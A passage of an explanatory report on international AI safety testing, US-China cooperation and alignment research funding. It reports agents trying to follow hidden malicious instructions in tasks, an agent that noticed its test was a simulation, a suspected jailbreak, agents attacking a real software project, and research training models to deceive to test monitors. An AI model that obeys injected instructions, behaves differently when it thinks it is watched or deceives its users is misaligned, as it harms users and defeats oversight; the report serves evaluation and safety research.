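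In Canada's tests, both agents were safer in English than in Farsi overall, but safer in Farsi when a harmless task contained a hidden malicious instruction. An official who saw only the pass rates would have concluded that the agents were better at resisting such instructions in Farsi. The Canadian team looked at what the agents had done and concluded that they had often tried to follow the instruction but failed because they were worse at using the tools in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

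Automated grading was also less reliable for agents than for chatbots. The two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They usually erred by being too lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. For most kinds of task, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This is a problem for governments with small teams, which have the most to gain from automated grading but may have to use it in the languages where it works worst.

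Some agents noticed that the test was not real. One created a false identity for a US Social Security number application and described the task as a simulation that people should use responsibly. Its behaviour in the test may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do for a real customer. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools. They also found that translating tools is harder than translating questions, because a translator who changes a name in the task must also change it throughout the tool's code, or the tool stops working.

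Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. France rewrote the judges' instructions and tried them with another model. South Korea tested whether the agents' safety changed with their size or with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Larger models generally did better, but temperature made no significant difference.

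### What the hacking tests got wrong

Britain led the hacking part of the exercise. Testers from Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models, which they called E and F, on 119 challenges from two public sets, giving each model ten attempts per challenge. They then varied one setting at a time. Colleagues from Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

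The choice of challenges affected the scores far more than any setting did. Removing one of the agents' tools or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. After five attempts at each task, further attempts hardly reduced the uncertainty in the overall success rate, which is useful to an institute that pays for every run.

Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, brought almost no extra successes. Model E often reached the limit, but mostly because it was repeating itself. Higher limits have helped stronger models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which was still improving at 100 million tokens. Seah and colleagues had warned that more capable models might need higher limits, and advised testers to find out before the full test where extra tokens stop helping.

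Several failures were the testers' fault. One challenge told the agents to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In one of the two sets, keyword searches found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The agents could still have solved these tasks another way, so the percentages don't measure how many successes they lost. But reporting the raw scores would have made the models look weaker than they were.

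The report contradicts itself on how temperature affects two of the models. In the detailed analysis, Model E gets worse as the temperature rises and Model F is hardly affected. The list of key findings reverses the two, and UK AISI's summary repeats that version. The detailed analysis is almost certainly right, because it gives the underlying figures, which show Model E's average score falling by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The mistake probably did little harm, since the models are anonymous. It also shows why the Network tells evaluators to keep full records, because a reader could catch the error only by checking the detailed results.

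The United States helped run the pilot and contributed analysis to the hacking tests of February 2025. It is not among the participants in the agent exercise, which came out the month after Lutnick gave the US centre its new mandate, though its absence may be unrelated to that change. The other members still benefited from American work, because they used a version of one set of challenges that the US centre had published. They were also able to run the exercise without US participation, which would have been much harder if the tests had depended on unreleased American models.

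### A manual and free software for newcomers

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned much of this experience into advice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a step-by-step guide for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It builds on American draft guidance and draws on lessons the UK institute has published.

A Kenyan team could use it if the government wanted to know whether an open-weight model understands written complaints in Kiswahili well enough to sort them. The team would first write down what it is measuring and which decision the result will inform. It would then look for a suitable test, check how the test was made, and make sure it is not so easy or so hard that every model gets the same score.

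Next, the team divides the questions into three groups that do not overlap. It uses two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, about 70 to 80% to improve the instructions, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. If the team used the same questions to improve the instructions and measure the score, the instructions would happen to suit those questions, and the model would look better than it is. According to the guide, reusing questions in this way is one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

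The split makes the final score less precise when a test is small. With 500 questions, the final group might contain 125. At a score of 80%, the standard error would be √(0.80 × 0.20 / 125), or about 3.6 points, compared with 1.8 points for all 500. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. A team with a small test might therefore tune on fewer questions and keep more for the final group.

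The team then does a small trial run to catch mistakes, such as the wrong file name in the agent exercise. It records the model version, the company serving the model and all the settings, and saves every answer. If a model does the grading, people check a sample of its grades. The team also reads failed answers and looks for cheating, for example by a model that found the solutions online. Finally, it reports the score with its uncertainty.

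Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, sends questions to the model, handles errors and records the answers. It also comes with many public tests. Testers can build an evaluation from separate parts, so they can swap in a different model without rewriting the test. Singapore's institute used Moonshot, a similar open-source tool, for the language and agent exercises. The members put the language exercise's questions and measures on Moonshot for anyone to use.

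This work helps Kenya avoid mistakes that took richer institutes weeks to find, and it will make Kenya's results easier to compare with theirs. Kenya needs no permission from the US government or a developer to start. Its staff have also practised on the joint exercises, and that practice may be more useful than the manual.

The guide does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results, and Kenya will need to do both. There are fewer good tests in Kiswahili than in English, so a Kenyan team would soon have to write its own, as it did for the fraud tasks. The software is free, but that does not cover the cost of computing power or of people to check the grading.

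The Network also hasn't settled what evaluators with little money should do first. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, France's institute suggests working out which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with light tests and going further only if they show something. For a team of three people, this may be the most useful advice the Network has produced.

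### What expert panels can tell a small country

Governments that can't run tests can still read what others have found. Two international bodies collect and assess this evidence.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and participating governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel. The writers review existing research and do not test models themselves. British diplomats help spread the results. For example, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026), the UK institute and a Korean research institute organised a discussion of that year's edition in May 2026, and the British embassy in Seoul hosted it.

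The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has broader membership. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. They include people from Uganda, Senegal, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and two from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, so the member from Uganda does not represent the Ugandan government and has no duty to brief it.

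The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, and the meeting heard an objection that the panel overreached its mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. But the mandate is only to "synthesize and analyse existing research" in an annual report. It does not entitle the panel to a developer's internal tests or a safety institute's confidential results.

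According to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the panel launched a preliminary report in New York on 1 July 2026 to give governments a shared base of evidence. The United Nations says the panel "levels the information playing field" by making complex assessments accessible to all member states. That is a fair description of what the panel could do for published research. A ministry in Saint Kitts and Nevis can't read thousands of technical papers or judge which ones are sound. With a good summary, its officials can learn which risks have strong evidence behind them, ask better questions of companies that want to sell them AI, and take part in UN discussions without relying on American or Chinese accounts.

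An annual report is much less useful as a warning, because test results can go out of date within weeks, as some of the UK institute's results for Mythos Preview did. A small country that wants to know whether the latest model puts its power company at risk needs to hear from someone who has tested that model.

Both bodies also depend on what testers and developers choose to publish. If the US centre continues to withhold its findings, the panels will have less to assess, and the countries that rely on them will lose information even without being denied access to a model.

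### What India gained as a summit host

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute announced beforehand that the Network planned to meet there to compare lessons and agree on its next priorities. Hosting gave India contact with the leading government testers, although it is still not a member of the Network.

The summit also produced voluntary commitments related to how well AI works in different languages. India has an obvious interest in this, and the Network had already tested models in Telugu and Hindi without India's participation. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* warns that the commitments may become a "mere box-checking exercise" unless more organisations, research and money support them.

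An Indian professor also sits on the UN panel, according to United Nations in India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*, but the UN itself selected the professor. Hosting visibly brought attention to India's priorities, but there is no public sign that it gave India access to closed models.

### The complaint in Seoul

When safety institutes met in Seoul in July 2026, some delegates were more concerned about US restrictions than about how to run a good evaluation. A US order in June had shut foreigners out of Anthropic's best models. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that these delegates called for the US government to share relevant information earlier if it planned to do something similar again.

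The account comes only from Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's institute. Kim also said that tighter American and Chinese controls could put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage. South Korea is one of those countries, so Kim has a reason to emphasize the risk, but the worry is easy to believe after what happened to Britain.

The US centre belongs to the Network and may have known more than its partners, since it had apparently evaluated the risk behind the June order. But the decision was the commerce secretary's to make, and the centre's staff had no obvious authority to warn colleagues abroad about it and no duty to do so under the Network's rules.

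The delegates were asking for something fairly small. Even a few days' confidential notice would have let the UK institute finish its quickest tests and tell other governments what it had found. Washington could have given that notice without revealing how the suspected jailbreak worked. It might still have refused, because a warning to nine other members could leak to the company or to the people the order was meant to stop. Warning only the one institute that was testing the models would have carried much less risk.

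## What the United States and China can share

In September 2026, the United States agreed to set up a channel with China, which is not in the Network, for warnings about serious AI incidents. Two months earlier, allied delegates in Seoul had asked Washington for earlier notice of its restrictions. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give its main rival access to an unreleased model, but they might share research on making such models safe or on checking each other's promises about them.

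### Why rivals cooperate on dangerous technology

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) begins with cases in which rivals had good reasons to work together. Some risks are too big for one country to manage. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rivals may also want to make each other more predictable, as when the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. And they may want to share the cost of an expensive project, as the United States and Russia did with the International Space Station.

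Sometimes the leading country gives a safety technology away. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

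A reliable way to stop an AI system from copying itself without permission might be a modern equivalent. But AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology they protect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes models safer but also improves their performance, so a country that shares an improved version of the method may help its rival build a better product.

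### What each side may fear

Bucknall and colleagues judge an area of research by four risks:

- The work might advance the most capable models in general, including their dangerous abilities.
- It might help the rival more than it helps the country sharing it.
- It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in the power grid.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

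The first two risks are easy to confuse. If a joint project makes training cheaper for everyone, the frontier advances, but the gap between the two countries may stay the same. If one country already knew the technique, only the other gains, and the gap narrows. The second risk therefore matters most to the country that is ahead.

They apply these risks to four areas in which governments or researchers have already cooperated or proposed to. The table condenses their reasoning.

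| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Unlikely if it only confirms a claim | Little, if both sides already know the claim | Possible, because inspectors may see more than they need to | Possible, through a hidden flaw that lets a cheat pass |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing less sensitive topics | Not directly, but a state can bend standards in its own favour |
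| Infrastructure | Possible, because tools have many uses | Possible, though shared use is easier to watch | Possible if it builds on national systems | Possible, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Possible, through elicitation methods | Likely for subjects such as hacking | Low for shared question sets, higher for joint tests |

They conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against trying the latter two.

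### Checking a claim without learning a secret

Verification is relatively safe because it can be limited to confirming what the rival has already been told. Finding out which data a developer used to train a model would reveal a secret, but checking whether it used a dataset that both sides already have would reveal much less.

Suppose the two countries agreed to declare every training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. An inspector visits a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Even at full capacity, these chips would need

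10²⁵ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

to reach the threshold. If the inspector can confirm the number and type of chips, and that the run lasted only a week, the run was below the threshold. The inspector doesn't need to see the code or the data, or know how efficiently the company uses its chips. The figures are invented, but the method works with any others.

Inspecting a data centre would not reveal that a company had continued a training run in another, undeclared one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest adding other checks, such as spot checks of chip shipments. The inspector would also see the building's security systems, and a country that helped to write the verification software could hide a flaw in it. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find faults. Joint development would also help because neither government would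 trust a tool that the other had built alone.

These methods were at an early stage in 2025. The two countries could work on them together now, but they could not yet base a treaty on them.

### Writing down what both sides know

Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, such as what a developer should do before a release or what counts as an AI incident. Experts can write them from existing knowledge, which does little to advance the technology, and can leave out anything sensitive. The main danger is political, because countries use standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese actors who pushed standards through an international telecommunications body and then enforced them on foreign companies in China, but they consider such misuse an exception.

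They put reviews of existing research in the same category. Both countries have already contributed to one, the International AI Safety Report, whose interim edition in May 2024 involved 30 countries.

### Why shared tools and tests are harder

Infrastructure ranges from free testing software to a shared supercomputer. The software is fairly safe to share, and anyone in China can already download the UK institute's Inspect. A supercomputer is riskier because a partner could use it to train a harmful model. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a shared system would at least make it easier to notice if a rival was close to a decisive advantage. This seems optimistic, since the rival could learn on the shared machine and do the sensitive work at home.

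Evaluations mostly measure models without improving them, but developers can use the testers' elicitation techniques to improve a model's performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some models' built-in instructions now include it.

The problem is greatest in tests for biological and nuclear weapons. A government testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen needs to ask about the difficult steps, and needs experts who can recognise a correct answer. If it gave those questions to a rival, it would reveal what its own scientists know and which attacks it fears most. The answers could help someone build the weapon, and the rival could use the score to tell whether its own model was getting better at the task. For nuclear weapons, even the questions might be classified. Allies are careful too. The UK institute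 did not publish its biology results from the joint tests with the Americans.

The inspector at the data centre could answer the question by counting chips and hours. But a weapons test measures the dangerous knowledge itself, so the testers can't remove that knowledge without making the test useless. The two countries could still discuss how many times to run a test and how to report uncertainty, and then each use its own secret questions. They could also test together for less sensitive problems, such as a model's tendency to give false information.

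The analysis considers only the risks of cooperation, not how much cooperation in each area would achieve. None of its authors worked at a Chinese institution, so it may miss some of what Beijing fears. Its findings also imply that the information rivals can most easily share reveals the least about what the other side's best models can do. A verification scheme might show China how long an American company had trained a model, but not whether that model could design a pathogen.

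### Scientists and institutions

American and Chinese scientists have cooperated much more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the two countries work together more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. In their data on AI safety papers, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American researchers, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

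Some of this contact happens in unofficial talks, where experts cannot commit their governments. At one such meeting, in Venice, Western and Chinese academics identified verification as a possible area of cooperation.

The most detailed shared plan is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025. Scientists from American and Chinese universities helped write it. It divides AI safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It also compares AI developers to rival aircraft makers, which share safety information because a crash is bad for all of them. The plan gives scientists in both countries a common list of research problems, but it doesn't provide funding or access to models.

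China has no single equivalent of the UK institute. Its closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing universities and laboratories that introduced itself abroad in February 2025. A research institute under the industry ministry has also published voluntary safety commitments, which 17 Chinese companies signed in the first round, according to sources listed by Bucknall and colleagues. Neither body takes part in the Network, and an invitation seems unlikely while the US centre's stated purpose there includes countering "authoritarian influence".

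In July 2026 China launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Unlike the Network, the organisation promises use of the technology more than knowledge of its dangers.

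### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during the Biden administration. President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States proposed that the two sides notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. But on 24 September Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that AI should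 remain "always under human control".

The next day the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of the agreement, which use nearly the same words. The most visible difference is the name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". But the Chinese government's version and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both use "AI".

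The missing definition of an incident matters much more than the name. Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but by 17 November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials would need to know, for example, whether an event like the British tests in the summer of 2026 counts. In those tests, AI agents using American models attacked a real software project and caused little harm. Chinese open-weight models raise another problem because their developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

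Bucknall and colleagues consider a common definition of an incident to be one of the protocols suitable for rivals, so this gap should be among the easier ones to fill. The two countries would have to agree on what kind of harm to report, how severe it must be and who should hear about it, but neither would have to show the other a model.

That same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested to the UN Security Council that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and only then create a global alert system. The two governments began with the alerts instead. This may be more practical, because a warning is useful even if nobody can verify it, while a ban that nobody can verify requires trust that the two sides lack.

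### What came of it in November

On 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would be a step towards shared research. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later for about an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

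Afterwards, Bessent emphasised the military result. He said both presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters story on AsiaOne, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

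The September dialogue, which took place, is the clearest step the United States and China have taken beyond statements. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries agree on goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. On the public evidence, the two countries have reached only coordination. A channel with named staff, or one joint paper on test methods, would be a modest form of collaboration.

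The United States took firmer action to restrict China than to cooperate with it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent said an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The dialogue also depends on the trade talks that produced it. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng. Britain's experience with its technology deal suggests that a tariff dispute could easily delay work on AI safety.

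### The accord on protecting AI technology

In the same week as the new chip restrictions, the United States and its partners announced the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that nine governments had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, the State Department's list also includes Singapore, bringing the total to ten.

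The signatories promised to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage if stolen or illegally acquired, according to a Financial Times report cited in 박's *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026). The declaration covers goods, software, know-how, ports, energy supplies and communications. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

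The agreement could still hinder research with China. Some ways of verifying what a chip has been used for require detailed knowledge of how the chip works, the kind of knowledge the signatories want to guard. A British university that wanted to study such methods with a Chinese partner might now have to ask its government first. Work on incident definitions should be unaffected.

China's Science and Technology Daily, in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), dismissed the declaration as political. A state newspaper could hardly have welcomed it. But Bessent probably wouldn't have accepted the implied choice between security and cooperation either, since he defended chip restrictions and promoted the dialogue in the same month.

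### Whether other countries must choose a side

The declaration's published commitments neither require signatories to avoid Chinese institutions nor give them a right to test American models. Britain signed, but it had gained access to those models through its own agreements with developers, and Washington had interrupted that access two months earlier. India also signed but is still not a member of the Network.

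According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains that had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan after its June summit. Critics complain that it is non-binding and leaves out important countries such as Canada. Yet Canada belongs to the Network and has its own agreement with Britain, so a country can evidently cooperate with America's allies on AI safety without joining Pax Silica.

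Singapore has gone furthest in working with both the United States and China. It hosted the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, ran much of the Network's joint testing and, according to the State Department's list, signed the declaration in November. Other small countries may find this hard to copy, because Singapore already had technical staff and good relations with both powers.

A country faces more pressure to choose between the United States and China when it wants access to a closed American model. Because the United States worries about partners with close ties to China, the country's government may have to show that Chinese partners can't reach the model, for instance by keeping its testing institute separate from companies that use Chinese equipment. This restricts the institute more than the country's whole foreign policy, but the US government decides how much separation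 is enough.

Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Countries in Pakistan's position give up little by joining, since nobody had offered them early access to closed American models, but South Korea and Japan have much more to lose.

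## Shared research funds, computing power and staff

In the summer of 2025, researchers in any country, including Pakistan, could apply for up to £1 million from the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for AI safety research. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. With a grant, a country's scientists can study the same problems as researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI and can usually publish what they find. Unlike a testing agreement, a grant doesn't give them access to those companies' unreleased models.

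### From a shared budget to a grant

The UK institute opened the fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The UK government invited partners to contribute research grants, cloud computing or investment in start-ups. The first partners included Canada's safety institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, two British research funders, several philanthropies, Anthropic, and Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power.

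According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could score applications by its own criteria and set its own conditions for the grants it paid. The partners therefore shared a call for proposals and the work of sorting applications more than they pooled their money. This probably makes it easier for governments to join, because ministers can tell taxpayers which projects their money paid for.

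An application went through six steps:

1. Applicants had six weeks to send an outline, with up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve.
2. The institute's staff checked that the applicants were eligible, then judged whether the project was relevant, feasible, original and useful, and whether the team could deliver it.
3. Each shortlisted team spent about four weeks improving its plan and budget with a "research sponsor", an expert from the institute.
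4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications, and the funders made their decisions.
5. Winners signed an agreement and received their money monthly in arrears, as long as they reported on agreed milestones.
6. At the end, they sent in a final report.

The timetable allowed one week for the second step. More than 800 applications arrived, so staff had to process over 100 a day if they kept to the timetable. Applicants rejected at this stage received no individual feedback, which is hard on newcomers, who would have learned the most from it.

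Winners own what they invent, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says the project gets a free worldwide licence to use the results and can pass that licence on to others. If a Canadian university built a tool for monitoring AI agents, British testers could use it without paying. Publication rules depend on the funder and are likely to be strictest for start-ups that take private investment.

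Some of the conditions favour established institutions. The fund pays in arrears, so somebody else has to cover the first salaries, although it could make one advance payment in exceptional cases. The grants also don't cover training or equipment that will mainly be useful after the project ends, and UK AISI expects teams to already have the skills they need. Such a fund can therefore support a country's few good researchers, but it can't produce researchers where there are none, though a grant can pay PhD students for work on the project.

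### Who paid and who won

The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, posted that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that the fund needed £13–17 million more. In February 2026 new partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's safety institute, added £12 million. This raised the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money.

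The fund supported 60 of the 101 shortlisted projects, so fewer than 8% of all applications succeeded. If it spends the whole £27 million on them, the average grant will be £450,000.

Those 60 projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, so applicants in at least 34 other countries got nothing. The three projects that UK AISI chose to describe are all North American: one at Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, one led by economists at Yale and MIT, and one at Stanford. This doesn't show that the selection was unfair, because a fund that picks the best proposals from anywhere will send most of its money to places that already have strong researchers.

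Advisers with no stake in the outcome are also hard to find in a field this small. Bengio is one of the fund's seven expert advisers and founded an organisation that won a grant. The advisers guide the fund's direction, while a separate panel assesses applications, and the institute said it would take conflicts of interest into account.

The companies' role raises a similar question, because outside researchers are supposed to be independent of them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its grant did not influence the selection and only increased the number of projects the fund could afford. Experts had already reviewed the proposals when OpenAI joined, which supports this claim. But a fund that needs company money for its next round has some reason to avoid annoying the companies. People also move between the fund's backers. Matt Clifford resigned in September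 2026 as chair of ARIA, a British research agency that supports the fund, over a role at Anthropic, another backer. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that the chair of a parliamentary committee said questions about conflicts of interest remained.

The fund is large for its field. Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder of this research, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. ARIA's own programme, Safeguarded AI, was far bigger, at £59 million.

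It is too early to judge the results. Many projects were still running in December 2026, because they last one year by default and up to two. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a September paper, lists the fund as one of its two funding sources. It examines a method of improving a model's behaviour by adding suitable texts partway through its training.

The institute had promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A university abroad that had hired someone in the hope of a second grant would have had to pay the salary from other funds.

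### A project on very rare failures

Canada paid for four of the projects, all at Canadian universities. Each received C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, plus computing power and expert support (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). By joining the international fund, Canada gained a share in the British institute's expertise while spending its own contribution at home, and the coalition gained four more projects.

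One of them, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, is about failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find. Suppose testers ask a model 10,000 dangerous questions and it refuses every time. Its true failure rate could still be as high as the value of p for which

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 3 in 10,000. (The 0.05 means that a model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test.) If people put ten million such questions to the model, it could give up to 3,000 dangerous answers. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million questions without a single failure.

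Statisticians have methods for such problems, and Jiang plans to apply them to language models. A well-known one, splitting, divides a rare event into steps that are each less rare. Perhaps one conversation in 100 gets the model to discuss a forbidden subject at all, one in 100 of those gets it to give some useful detail, and one in 100 of those gets it to give full instructions. The overall rate is then one in a million. Testers can run 10,000 conversations, keep the 100 or so that reach the first step, and start the next 10,000 from there. In the ideal case, they can estimate the rate to within about 17% after 30,000 conversations, while direct testing would need about 33 million for the same precision. But testers have to choose the right steps, and they will miss failures that happen some other way.

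A team can develop a method like this on an open-weight model, and the UK institute could then use it on a closed one.

### Funds with other rules

The UK institute also has a smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

Canada's own programme does more to train people. It has a budget of C$27 million (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*) and awarded C$2.4 million in grants to 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten projects received one-year Catalyst Grants of C$100,000, which support up to two postdoctoral researchers each (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*), or up to 20 in total. CIFAR announced that the programme's 2026 projects include one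 with partners at Cornell University and two American research organisations, so a national scheme can still bring in knowledge from abroad.

Among private schemes, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and favours people who will work there in person. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers people doing safety research on open-weight models up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service.

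| Scheme | Who can take part | What they get | Where the money is spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project | Teams in any country | £50,000 to £1 million, computing power, expert advice | At the winners' institutions, in eight countries |
| Challenge Fund | Universities and non-profits in any country | £50,000 to £200,000 | At the winners' institutions |
| Canadian Catalyst Grants | Canadian teams, sometimes with foreign partners | C$100,000 for a year in 2025 | Mostly in Canada |
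| Foresight hubs | Preferably people who work at the hub | Grants, office space, computing power | San Francisco and Berlin |
| Thinking Machines Lab | People studying the safety of open-weight models | Up to $50,000 in credits | On the company's service |

An open call suits a funder that wants the best ideas, wherever they come from. A government that wants its own experts in five years would do better with something like the Canadian design. The hubs may be the hardest for a researcher from a poorer country to use, because someone who can't get a visa can't take up a grant to work in San Francisco.

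### Computing power without the newest model

The Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in AWS credits, according to CIFAR. AWS owns and runs the machines, and grant winners use them until their credits run out. They could also ask for machines that no other customer used if their work was too sensitive for shared hardware.

Governments can also lend computing power, as Britain promised to do for Canada in 2024. The partner then depends on the host government's priorities rather than on a company's willingness to provide it.

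A rough calculation shows what the AWS credits can do. Divided equally among 60 projects, £5 million comes to about £83,000 each. If an hour on one AI chip costs £2, each project gets about 42,000 hours, enough to run 58 chips for a month. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, those chips could perform

42,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ operations,

or 1.5% of the 10²⁵ at which the EU's strictest rules for AI models begin. The price is invented, and some projects need no computers at all, but even ten times as much would not be enough to build a frontier model. Governments that want to own one together, as some people have proposed, would need a completely different budget.

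It is plenty for many safety experiments, though. Researchers can take an open-weight model, train it to deceive its users, and see whether a monitoring system notices. They can also change how training works. The Stanford project is testing whether a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights as it learns, makes the outcome of training easier to predict. The researchers have to train models themselves for this, so access to a company's finished product would hardly help.

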